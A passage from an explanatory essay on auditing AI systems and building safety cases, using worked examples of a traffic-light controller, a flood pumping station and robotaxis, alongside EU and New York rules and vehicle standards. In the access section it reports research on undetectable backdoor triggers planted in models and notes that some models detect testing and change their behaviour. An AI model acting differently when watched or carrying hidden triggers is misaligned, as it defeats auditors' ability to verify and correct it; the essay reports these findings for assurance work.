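| What it includes | The program that sets the green times | The model, cameras, settings and roadside equipment | The product, its operators, repair firm, data suppliers and neighbouring road authorities |
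| Evidence needed | Test runs, training data, known errors | Site measurements, settings, logs, alarm tests | Contracts, rotas, interviews, drills, notices of changes |
| Who holds it | The vendor | The city and the installer | The city and several other organisations |
| A failure it could find | The model misjudges queues in rain | A camera points at the pavement | Nobody is on duty to answer an alarm |
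| A failure it could not find | Wrong settings at one junction | A data supplier fills gaps with old averages | A supplier withholds a fact that matters |

At one junction, the installer has entered the width of a pedestrian crossing as 12 metres when it is 18. The controller calculates the crossing time using a walking speed of 1.2 metres a second, so it allows 10 seconds instead of 15. Someone walking at that speed still has 6 metres to go when the time runs out.

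An auditor of the model could simulate thousands of crossings and correctly report that it always allows enough time for the width it receives, while an auditor of the installed product could find the error with a tape measure, but only if she visits that junction. If three of the 60 junctions have such an error and she picks ten at random, she has a 57% chance of missing all three. She would have to visit 38 junctions for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

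Other failures appear only when someone compares documents from different organisations. When a camera fails, the controller switches to a fixed plan and sends an alarm to the control room. The repair firm's contract gives it 72 hours from the moment an operator reports the fault. According to the city's rota, nobody works in the control room between 6 p.m. on Friday and 8 a.m. on Monday. A camera that fails at 6 p.m. on Friday can therefore stay out of order for 134 hours, until Thursday morning, without anyone breaking a rule. Because the alarm works, the installed product would probably pass an audit.

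Of the three audits, only the service audit is likely to find this gap, but its auditor has to divide her time among many organisations, some of which have no duty to answer her. She will probably spend less time testing the model, and may miss a rare error that a specialist would have caught.

### What different levels of access can establish

Much of the research on access concerns audits of models. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues compared three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and see the outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor examine and experiment with the model's internal workings. "Outside-the-box" access covers information such as the model's training data, code and documentation, and the developer's own test results.

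An auditor with black-box access can prove that a failure exists by finding one bad output, but finding none is much weaker evidence that no failure exists. If the controller makes a dangerous choice for one input in 100,000, an auditor who tries 30,000 inputs at random has a 74% chance of missing it. White-box access lets her use the model's internal calculations to search for inputs that cause failures, which can be far more efficient than random testing. Outside-the-box access might show her that the training data contains no examples of snow, so that she tests snow first.

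Even white-box access has limits. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that a dishonest developer could plant a hidden trigger in a model. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical amount of black-box testing would find an input on which the altered model differs from the original. For one type of model, they proved that an auditor could not detect the trigger even with the complete model and its training data. These results concern deliberate sabotage and don't show that ordinary errors are equally hard to find.

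Rost argues that disclosure works well against secrecy but less well as AI systems become more capable than the people overseeing them. His example of secrecy is COMPAS, a program used in American courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify its proprietary method, but Rost thinks a reviewer with statistical training could if the company disclosed it. Some recent models detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, and access to their internal workings and training logs does not fully solve that problem. Rost presents this pattern as a hypothesis, based on six ways of governing AI that he rated without a second assessor. The sample also cannot show whether oversight fails because the models are more capable or because the institutions overseeing them are weaker.

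For the city's controller, outside-the-box access would probably add the most. But even a vendor that shares everything it has cannot show an auditor the control-room rota or the speed supplier's method. To audit the whole service, she needs access to several organisations, and a single label such as "full access" can mislead readers about what she saw.

### The audit of Waymo's remote assistance

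Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited two of its programmes over several months. One was remote assistance, which TÜV SÜD assessed against criteria from a best-practice document on the subject by the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry body. The auditors examined how Waymo trains its assistants and carries out its procedures, and spent several days observing operations on site. They confirmed that the company's policies and practices followed the AVSC document.

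The other audit examined how Waymo manages its safety case, the structured argument that its cars are acceptably safe. TÜV SÜD read Waymo's policies, interviewed staff, and compared the company's processes with another AVSC document and the international standard ISO 15026-2. An auditor can confirm that a company has a sound process for making such an argument without confirming the argument's conclusion.

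The remote-assistance audit included a site visit, which makes it more informative than a review of paperwork, because assistants may not follow the manual in practice. However, the announcement gives no error rate for their answers and no limit on how many questions they can handle at once. Waymo also writes that the audit "verifies over a decade of engineering rigor and operational excellence", a much larger claim than a comparison with a best-practice document can support.

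The backlog of requests during the San Francisco power cut a month later does not show that the audit was faulty. Assistants can be trained exactly as the industry recommends and still get more requests than they can answer. To judge whether the auditors overlooked something, one would need to know whether their criteria covered a sudden surge in requests, and that information is not in the announcement.

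Where the criteria come from also matters. Waymo (2024) had earlier announced a TÜV SÜD review of its programme for working with emergency crews, also against industry best practices. In the announcement, its head of safety best practices said the company had "spent years informing industry best practices". There is good reason to involve people who run such a service, because they know what is practical. But a fire chief might have wanted different criteria, such as how quickly someone can move a stopped car out of the road.

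### How European law divides the system

Legal categories can also determine the scope of an audit. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. In the traffic-light example, the vendor is the provider and the city is the deployer. The Act applies to any vendor that sells in the EU, wherever the vendor is based, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A neighbouring road authority that uses an ordinary timing plan is neither a provider nor a deployer, although its lights can hold up the city's traffic.

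The Act's heaviest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which include safety components of critical infrastructure such as road traffic and electricity supply. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) lists these duties, which include documentation, robustness, incident reporting and a design that lets people oversee the system. The provider normally carries out the required conformity assessment itself before selling the system, and the general duties for such infrastructure do not include an outside audit.

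The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, explain which systems count as safety components. They classify a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk, but not one that analyses traffic flow without directly changing the lights. By these examples, the city's controller could be high-risk while the company that supplies its speed figure stays outside the rules.

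The system is high-risk only if a member state has also officially identified the body using it as critical. The same controller could therefore be high-risk in a capital city but not in a small town, even if both have a railway crossing.

The draft partly accounts for interactions by requiring providers to classify several AI systems as one when they work together and jointly influence an individual decision. This prevents a vendor from avoiding the rules by splitting a product into harmless-looking modules. But it would not make the repair contract or the control-room rota part of the AI system.

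The legal category of high-risk systems can exclude systems that could contribute to harm indirectly. The European Commission gives the example of a system that forecasts imbalances on the electricity grid. It acknowledges that a malfunction could mislead the companies that rely on the forecasts and affect the stability of the grid. However, it does not classify the system as high-risk, because there is no direct link between the system and the potential harm. This may be a sensible way to limit legal duties, but an engineer looking for hazards that arise from interactions has reason to examine indirect links closely.

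The draft guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission notes that only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They also predate a July 2026 amendment that revised the definition of a safety component. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, but not if it is intended solely to improve performance, efficiency or convenience. A vendor that describes its controller only as a way to shorten journeys might now argue that it is not a safety component, although the draft's example suggests that it is.

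The amendment also postponed the high-risk rules. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. A system on the market or in service by the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline, which the original Act set at 2 August 2030. Cars come under their own safety legislation, so robotaxis and traffic lights are mostly subject to different rules.

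A "substantial modification" to an AI system can require a new conformity assessment. The term means a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A deployer who makes such a change to a high-risk system takes on the duties of a provider. The rule would cover a city that rebuilt its controller to do a different job, but it would not clearly cover a change outside the controller, such as the phone maker's new privacy setting. The list of changes that end an audit's validity should therefore be broader than the legal definition.

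Illinois's 2026 law places its audit duty on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The EU's high-risk rules mostly depend on a system's purpose instead, so they can apply to the vendor of a simple traffic controller. If the vendor had built its controller on a frontier model, an audit under the Illinois law might help the city judge the model's developer, but it would not show whether an installer had entered the correct width for a crossing.

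### New York City's audits of hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 leaves much of the decision about scope to the organisations it regulates. The law, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers automated tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

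The main criterion is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law does not require ratios for age or disability.

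The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer who gives the score a weight of 45% and an interview 55% could therefore conclude that the law does not apply, even if the score decides many close cases. The employer does not have to publish that conclusion.

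In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers with the help of 155 student investigators and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers might have broken the law, used no such tool, or decided that their tool was outside the law's scope. An outsider can't tell which, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

The same discretion makes the published audits harder to interpret. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have treated groups that evenly, but employers with worse results had a reason to stop using the tool or decide that it was out of scope. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 employers commission audits, 30 get a ratio below 0.8, and 25 of those 30 publish nothing. Readers would find 75 reports, 93% of them favourable, although only 70% of the tools had passed. Nobody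 knows how large this effect was in New York.

A closer check of compliance can find more potential violations. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

The EU faces a similar difficulty, because the provider decides what its system is for. The Act handles this better than the New York law in one respect. A provider who claims an exemption for a listed high-risk use, on the grounds that its system poses no significant risk, has to document the assessment and register the system. But this duty does not apply to a vendor who concludes that its controller is not a safety component, because the controller then falls outside the listed use. An inexpensive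 remedy would be to make organisations record every decision that a system is out of scope, with a reason, and let the regulator inspect a sample.

### Narrow audits and system-wide audits

Narrow audits have advantages regardless of New York's rules about who needs one. Anyone with the same data and method should get the same impact ratio, and a regulator can compare it with last year's figure or another employer's. A narrow audit is also cheap enough to repeat after each software release, and when it finds a failure, it is usually clear who has to fix it.

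A narrower audit can also be more thorough. Suppose the city can pay for 30 days of an auditor's time, and each junction takes half a day to inspect. If she examines only the installed product, she can visit the 38 junctions needed for a good chance of finding the wrong crossing widths and still have 11 days for other checks. If she examines the whole service and can spare five days for site visits, she will see ten junctions and will probably miss the errors.

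The argument for system-wide audits is that a narrow audit can be repeated many times and still miss problems outside its scope. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that the most serious weaknesses of AI in critical infrastructure come less from malfunction than from designs and interactions that fail to anticipate surprises. They base this on existing research and do not count failures of each kind. If they are right, the city could test its model every month for years and never discover that nobody answers alarms at weekends. Residents who read that the traffic lights had passed an audit would probably assume that it had covered the response to alarms.

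System-wide audits are harder to repeat, partly because competent analysts draw different control structures from the same sources. They can also end in recommendations so general that no one has to act on them. But a system-wide audit can still use a precise criterion. The town with the level crossing could require its lights to turn red within five seconds whenever a queue comes within four car lengths of the rails, even when no phones are reporting. Testing this would involve the town, the phone-data company and the county, but two auditors timing the lights should agree on the result.

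Such a test can only check for hazards that somebody has already identified. Finding new ones requires interviewing people, reading contracts and diagramming the whole system. The town could commission such an open-ended review every few years and turn each hazard it finds into a test with a precise criterion. It could then repeat the tests after every software release and every change to the county's timing plan, if the county agrees to announce its changes in advance.

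## Building a safety case on an incomplete description

An auditor can establish whether a system met certain criteria on certain dates, but someone still has to decide whether to switch it on, usually with an incomplete description of it. A safety case sets out the reasons for that decision in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated context.

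### A safety case for a pumping station

Suppose a low-lying district has an underpass that floods easily. Rainwater runs into an underground well, and three electric pumps lift it into a river. A learned model uses the water level and a rain forecast to control when each pump starts. If the water in the well reaches 4 metres, it spills into the underpass.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the three main parts of a safety case. A claim states a property of the system or its environment. Evidence is the observations, measurements or experiments that support a claim. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence, through smaller claims, to the top claim. Context and assumptions limit what the argument can show. The context describes the system and the setting in which the claims are meant to hold, and an assumption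 is a statement that the argument relies on without proving it.

| Element | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The water stays below 4 metres | The three claims below |
| Claim 1 | The model starts enough pumps in time for any inflow up to 500 litres a second | 3,000 simulated storms without a flood |
| Claim 2 | The three pumps together remove 600 litres a second | A flow test in May |
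| Claim 3 | The level sensor is accurate to 5 centimetres | A calibration in May |
| Context | The station drains only the area on the 2021 drainage map, which sends it at most 500 litres a second | The map and ten years of records |
| Assumption | The mains power stays on | None |

The argument is that water flows in at no more than 500 litres a second, the model detects the rising water and starts enough pumps, and the pumps can remove 600 litres a second, so the water never reaches 4 metres.

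Last spring, however, the county connected the drains of a new car park to the same pipe. In a heavy storm the station now receives 700 litres a second. Even with all three pumps running, the well still gains 100 litres a second. It has room for 60,000 more litres at that point, so the underpass starts to flood after ten minutes.

All three lower claims are still true. The reasoning is also logically valid, because the top claim would follow if everything below it were true. But one false statement about the context is enough to defeat the argument. Another 3,000 simulated storms would not have revealed the problem, because the engineers would have based them on the same map.

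### Writing the case in five steps

An engineer who knows that her description is incomplete can write the case in five steps:

1. State the system in its context.
2. Define the operational design domain.
3. Make the assumptions explicit.
4. Look for evidence against each claim.
5. State what remains unknown.

The boundary record and the list of dependencies provide most of the information needed for the first step. Each context statement should have a source and a date. A reader would at least have known where to look if the statement had cited "the 2021 drainage map, not checked since".

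The operational design domain lists the conditions in which the system is meant to work. Each one needs a way to detect that it no longer holds, and a response:

| Condition | How the station detects a departure | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Inflow of at most 500 litres a second | A flow meter on the inlet pipe | Run all pumps and close the underpass |
| At least eight of any ten level readings arrive | The controller counts them | Call an operator to run the pumps by hand |
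| The mains power is on | A battery-powered alarm | Close the underpass and send a generator |

The responses matter because a system can leave its domain while operating. The flow meter would give the town ten minutes to lower a barrier across the underpass, although it would not remove any water. That would protect the town even though its engineers had never heard of the car park.

Departures are harder to detect on a road. A car that may drive only in clear weather has to recognise fog, and the National Academies recommend training its detector on examples of all the ways the car could leave its domain. Any estimate of the detector's error rate then assumes that these examples resemble future departures, which nobody can check before the car goes into service. They suggest having independent teams collect the test examples, since two teams are less likely to forget the same condition.

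For the third step, the engineer should look for assumptions hidden in her evidence as well as those she wrote down. The storm simulations, for instance, may depend on each pump starting within five seconds and the rain forecast always arriving. Once she has written these assumptions down, she can give each one an owner and a sign that it still holds, as with any other part of the description.

The fourth step is to ask what would make each claim false. The pumps passed their flow test in clean water, but a storm washes leaves and rags into the well. Foam on the surface could make the level sensor give a false reading. The same question applies to the context, where a simple comparison would have helped. If the station pumps 40% more water per millimetre of rain than it did last year, water is probably arriving from somewhere not on the map.

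### Recording what the decision-maker does not understand

A good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, argue that this evidence is becoming less reliable, because companies work under time pressure and use AI to produce documents that look coherent whether or not anyone understands them. They propose that the person who approves a system should also write a short statement claiming that she understands it well enough to make the decision, and support that claim as she would any other.

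The statement covers the safety argument, the system in its context, the decision, and the reason for considering this decision rather than an alternative. The person approving the case should be able to explain each of these in their own words, trace the reasoning, predict what would follow from a change, challenge it, and say how the case could be revised. For example, the manager of the pumping station could be asked what would happen if one pump failed during a storm. The remaining two remove 400 litres a second, so even the old maximum inflow of 500 would flood the underpass. If she cannot work this out, she does not yet understand the case well enough to approve it.

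She does not have to understand everything herself. Barrett and colleagues let her rely on someone else's understanding if she knows what part it plays in the case and can justify her trust. She also keeps a register of what she does not grasp, with a separate judgement about whether her decision depends on it:

| What the manager does not fully understand | Her grasp of it | Does the decision depend on it? | What she does |
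|---|---|---|---|
| How the model weighs the rain forecast | Its role only | No, if something else can start the pumps | Records it |
| Which drains lead to the station | Partial | Yes | Asks the county before approving |
| How long local power cuts last | None | Yes | Asks the electricity company, or buys a generator |

The second judgement makes the register useful, because almost nobody understands every part of a large system and a list of everything unknown would be too long to act on. In the first row, the manager can tolerate an opaque model because the decision does not depend on how the model works. The gap in the second row looks like a clerical detail, but it is a reason not to approve the station yet.

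A safety case may include statements that engineers know are false, such as treating the water in the well as perfectly flat although the pumps make waves. Barrett and colleagues accept such simplifications if they are "true enough" for the decision. Waves of 3 centimetres hardly matter when the case leaves a margin of 40 centimetres, but they would matter if the margin were 2 centimetres.

The proposal is still at an early stage. Its developers tried it on an invented robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, and on the argument of a book about the dangers of superhuman AI. They report that looking for gaps in understanding led them to change the invented system and its safety argument. This is encouraging, but they assessed their own method and have not yet tried its tests of understanding on real decision-makers. A manager may also learn to give good answers about a case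 without getting better at noticing what it omits.

### When a guarantee about a model holds for the real system

Engineers sometimes have stronger evidence than simulated storms. For example, they may prove mathematically that the water in their model of the well never rises above 3.6 metres. But the proof applies only to the model, and the town wants to know whether the water in the actual well can rise above that level.

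Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, set out the missing link for cyber-physical systems, which are machines that computers control using sensors. In their notation, m is the model and x is the material that engineers used in designing or checking it, such as old rainfall data. The real system is w, and e stands for the conditions it meets in operation. A guarantee transfers from the model to the real system like this:

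(Ĝ holds for m and x) and (A holds for w, e, m and x) ⇒ (G holds for w and e)

Here Ĝ is the guarantee about the model, G is the guarantee about the real system, and A is the set of assumptions that connects them. For the pumping station, Ĝ is the proof about the 3.6 metres. The set A includes the assumptions that the real pumps perform like the modelled ones and that the real inflow stays within the modelled range. The new car park makes the second assumption false. The proof therefore no longer gives anyone a reason to believe that the underpass won't flood, although it may still not flood if the winter is dry.

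A proof can therefore be flawless and still be worth little if nobody has checked its assumptions. Li and colleagues examined the assumptions stated in 104 research papers from 2014 to 2024. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees and labelled each by topic, often with more than one label. Of the labels for assumptions, 53.8% concerned the model and only 8.5% concerned sensing or the interpretation of sensor data. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, and assumptions about perception were less prominent in safety guarantees than in those about feasibility or performance. Although many of the systems used neural networks, explicit assumptions about them were also rare.

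These figures suggest that researchers say least about the link most likely to fail when a camera operates in fog. But Li and colleagues surveyed published research and left out work on security and human-machine interaction, so the proportions may differ in industry. Some papers may also have included sensor errors in their models without listing them separately.

One paper in the survey gives an example of a usable assumption. Its safety guarantee holds only if at most k measurements are missing in any run of m. The pumping station's rule about eight readings in ten has this form, with m = 10 and k = 2. A program can check such a rule every second, but it cannot check an assumption like "the sensor is reliable".

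### What a record without failures can show

Much of the evidence in a safety case is a count of trials in which nothing went wrong. The rule of three, which also applied to encounters with school buses, converts that count into an upper limit on the failure rate. Its derivation shows why the trials have to be independent.

Suppose a robotaxi fleet has met 6,000 dark traffic signals, one at a time, and crossed every junction without a failure. If each crossing fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n crossings without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. An analyst can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p so large that this chance would be below 5%. The limit is the p for which

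(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is

p ≈ 3/n

For 6,000 crossings, the limit is 0.05%, or one failure in 2,000 dark signals. A single failure in the record would raise it to about 4.7/n, or 0.08%.

The record provides almost no evidence about how the fleet would handle a city-wide power cut. In a power cut, the signals fail together, the cars ask for help together, and each car's wait depends on how many others are waiting. The 6,000 trials are no longer independent, so the analyst has to count outages instead of signals. This fleet has been through none, so n is zero and the rule gives no limit on the failure rate. After one trouble-free outage, the equation with n = 1 would still allow a failure rate of 95%. Lowering that limit to 5% would take about 60 trouble-free outages.

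The two counts can differ widely. The San Francisco power cut added thousands of successful crossings to Waymo's record but only one outage, which went badly. An operator cannot wait for 60 power cuts, but it can calculate how long its queue of help requests would become, or hold a drill in which several hundred cars request help at once.

Even independent trials have to resemble real use. Bloomfield and Rushby list what a statistical argument from testing requires, including a random sample of the situations the system will meet, a correct way of telling success from failure, and a future that is like the past. The 3,000 simulated storms put an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate, but only for storms like the simulated ones.

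Testing alone can't establish very low failure rates. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, someone who has seen a system run for n hours without a failure, and knows nothing else about it, can give only about even odds that it will run for another n hours without one. Evidence for one failure in a billion hours, the standard for catastrophic failures in airliners, would take around 115,000 years of testing. Aircraft engineers need far less testing because they understand their designs in detail and have good reason to expect few faults. If they have 95% confidence in that expectation, n hours of failure-free testing can support a prediction for about 10n hours. Developers can't understand learned models in the same way, so they can't reduce testing by this method.

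### Trusting the AI component less

One response to this difficulty is to gather more evidence about the AI component, through better training data, more tests and attempts to explain its outputs. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to make the safety case depend less on the component, by surrounding it with simpler guards that check its behaviour and step in when it goes wrong.

The pumping station could have a float switch, a hollow ball that rises with the water and starts all three pumps at 3 metres regardless of the model's output. Suppose the town has 30 storms a year and wants the pumps to fail to start in at most one storm in 100,000. By the rule of three, showing this for the model alone would take 300,000 storms without a failure, or 10,000 years. If the float switch fails independently of the model, the town roughly needs to show only that the model fails at most once in 100 storms and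 the switch at most once in 1,000. Testing the model would then take 300 storms, which is ten years of real weather or a fairly modest simulation. A technician could test the switch by lifting the float 3,000 times in about 25 hours, though some of those tests should be in dirty water.

The saving depends on the two devices failing independently, but a power cut stops the pumps whichever device tries to start them. If one storm in 500 brings a long power cut, the pumps will fail at least that often, which is 200 times the town's target rate. The switch also does nothing about the car park, because it can only start the same three pumps. Guards protect against mistakes by the AI component but give little protection against mistakes in the description of everything else.

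Guards that share a sensor with the AI component are weaker still. If the level sensor sticks at 2 metres, both the model and a guard that reads the same sensor will leave the pumps off. Such common-cause errors are a particular problem for cars, whose driving software plans its actions using a picture of the surroundings that learned models build from sensor data. A guard can check every planned action against that picture, and engineers can verify that it does so correctly, but it will still approve a path through a pedestrian who is missing from the picture. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that such an arrangement cannot provide strong assurance, however simple the guard is.

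Giving the guard its own sensors and software helps, but how much is hard to establish, because nobody can run enough tests to prove that two systems fail independently. A guard that uses no AI avoids some of these problems but is crude. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a car that correctly identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, while a simple backup detects only an obstacle and slams on the brakes.

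They therefore recommend defence in depth, which means several layers of protection, each able to stop a failure that gets past the one before. Nuclear plants usually have a control system for normal running, a second system that keeps the plant within safe limits, and a third that shuts it down. Only the third needs the strongest assurance. The second makes emergency shutdowns, which are expensive, much rarer. In a car, the middle layer could use its own AI to change lanes early, so the emergency brake is seldom needed.

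A more experimental idea is to use several simple backups, each for a narrow set of conditions. Radar with emergency braking may suit slow traffic, while a system that uses cameras to look further ahead and slows the car may suit a motorway. The car then needs a dependable way to detect which conditions it is in. Bloomfield and Rushby think this detection may be simple enough to do without AI, but they offer it as a possibility to investigate.

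All of these layers work towards a state the designers consider safe. For most guards on cars, that state is standing still, but stationary cars were themselves the hazard during the San Francisco power cut. Bloomfield and Rushby mention robotaxis that obstruct emergency crews as a reason collision guards alone are not enough. A guard against that hazard would have to monitor the whole fleet and, for instance, pause new trips once 20 cars have waited more than two minutes.

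### Restricting the setting, inputs and outputs

Another way to depend less on an opaque model is to limit where it works and what it can do. Factories have long done this with robots. They often put stripes on the floor to keep people out of a robot's work envelope, the space its arm can reach. The robot doesn't need to recognise people if none can come near it.

*Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to models that process information. It builds on the principle, from the study of control systems, that a controller needs at least as much variety in its responses as its environment has in its states. If engineers can't make the controller more capable, they can simplify its environment.

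Asatiani and colleagues draw their evidence from a case study of a public-sector organisation that had to be able to account for its decisions but also wanted the accuracy of models that nobody could explain. The organisation set clear limits on where each model could act, chose and curated the training data, and controlled the sources of the inputs and the uses of the outputs. These precautions let it consider a wider range of models, including some inscrutable ones. The researchers stress that the technical limits worked only together with social ones, because people have to maintain the limits and adjust them when the work changes.

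The pumping station could have an envelope like this:

| What the town restricts | Restriction |
|---|---|
| Setting | The model controls this station only, and only up to an inflow of 500 litres a second |
| Training data | Storms recorded at this station, with known sensor faults removed |
| Inputs | A level that jumps by more than 20 centimetres in a second goes to an operator, not to the model |
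| Outputs | The model can start pumps early, but cannot switch any off above 3 metres |

The last row is especially valuable. It removes the model's most dangerous mistake without requiring anyone to know why the model might make it.

Envelopes can make a system less useful, and some systems are difficult to enclose. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a driverless shuttle bus on its own track needs no sophisticated perception. However, the bus can't collect passengers from their doors. A taxi company cannot enclose a city, and the more it restricts its cars, the less useful they are to passengers. The case study describes one organisation where the approach succeeded, and the work involved information rather than machinery, so it does not show how often envelopes fail or how well they would work against physical hazards.

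An envelope is also a set of assumptions about the outside world. If the county connects another drain, or a colleague starts using the model's outputs to plan road closures, one of those assumptions no longer holds, and the model's owner may not notice.

Safeguards and restrictions work best when a simple device can detect the hazard directly. A float switch can detect water at 3 metres, and a queue detector can detect cars standing on a railway line. In such cases, a town would usually gain more safety from installing the device than from another year of research on its model. But only something like a learned model can recognise in time that a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb. Developers then have to gather evidence about the model, and they should state in the safety case how much depends on it.

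### What the standards require

The main standard for safety cases in driverless vehicles is UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*. Its third edition, published in March 2023, was still current in mid-2026. The safety case has to cover an "item", which can include infrastructure, services and support processes as well as the vehicle, if they materially affect its safety. This boundary is wide enough that a robotaxi company could hardly leave out its remote assistants. The standard also lists topics to consider, but warns that the lists are not exhaustive and that meeting its requirements may not be sufficient.

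UL 4600 does not cover how well a human driver supervises a vehicle. A safety case for a system like Tesla's, which relies on the driver to watch the road, would need another basis for its most important assumption, that the driver will do so.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, deals with AI inside road vehicles. The International Organization for Standardization published the first edition in December 2024, as a specification rather than a full standard. It excludes the development of AI elements that are not part of the vehicle but covers "interactions" with them. If a company uses an AI program to sort its cars' requests for help, the specification covers the effect of a late answer on the car but not how the company built the program, so another part of the safety case has to cover the program's development.

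In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) works through the specification for a model that detects stop signs. Developers must define the input space, which includes both the situations the model will meet and the technical form of its inputs, such as image resolution. They must also tell the people responsible for the whole vehicle if the model does not fully meet its safety requirements or meets them for only part of the input space. This directly remedies one cause of system opacity, because the people who know a component's limits have to tell those who depend on it.

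One requirement in the example is that the model correctly detects stop signs in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres. Hawkins explains that such a figure depends on assumptions about the car's top speed, its worst braking performance, and how many frames the software needs before it acts. A car that brakes gently, at 2.5 m/s², needs 39 metres to stop from 50 km/h but 125 metres from 90 km/h. The same model could therefore be adequate in a town but dangerous on a country road.

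Meeting the 95% requirement also doesn't guarantee that the model will detect every sign. If the missed frames are independent, the chance of missing a sign in ten consecutive frames is about one in ten trillion. But a model could also reach 95% while never detecting one sign in 20, perhaps because leaves partly cover it, if the signs appear in equal numbers of frames. A developer could close this gap by stating the requirement per sign as well as per frame.

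The AMLAS method, which Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, gives guidance on building a safety case for a learned component. Developers start with the safety requirements of the whole system and descriptions of the system, its operating environment and the component's role. They then make arguments about data, training, testing and deployment. This order is sensible, but the method takes those descriptions as inputs, so if the description of the environment omits a car park, the later stages will build on that omission.

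These documents complement older car standards, including ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a fault. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that the older standards are insufficient for highly automated vehicles and turns to UL 4600 and ISO 5083. The contents list of ISO/PAS 8800 also includes a section on re-evaluating the argument periodically during operation. A company can follow all of these documents and still have a false statement in its context, but they require the statement to appear in a set place, where somebody else can notice that it is wrong.

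### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Leveson and others have objected that a safety case starts from the conclusion that the system is safe, so its writers tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away contrary evidence. They usually work for a company that wants approval, and a long, well-organised document can persuade reviewers who have little time.

In September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire. Many people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for more than 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork.

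Barrett and colleagues, who favour safety cases, accept that this can happen. They use the term "pathological coherence" for a case that fits together only because its writers have suppressed something. To detect it, they suggest asking whether the writers left out awkward facts, whether they recorded experts' disagreement or glossed over it, and whether the argument holds together only because they narrowed the system boundary. The last question would be a good one to ask the engineers at the pumping station. Barrett and colleagues also treat a decision-maker's unease as a reason to search further, even if she cannot yet say what is wrong.

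Questions alone may not be enough, because a biased writer can give biased answers. A stronger measure is to give a different person the job of defeating the case, and to judge her by the problems she finds rather than by whether the project finishes on time. Barrett and colleagues also suggest showing the decision-maker plausible but flawed automated reasoning to see whether she notices the flaw. The town could, for instance, add to a draft the false claim that two pumps are enough for an inflow of 500 litres a second, which a manager would approve only if she had not checked the figures.

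Such a challenger will still miss some things, particularly if she reads only the documents that the writers read. At the pumping station, she would have to telephone the county or walk upstream in the rain. Abolishing safety cases would not remove the bias. The people who wanted the station to open would still have their reasons for thinking it safe, but they might never write them down, and then an outsider would have no sentence about a 2021 drainage map to question.
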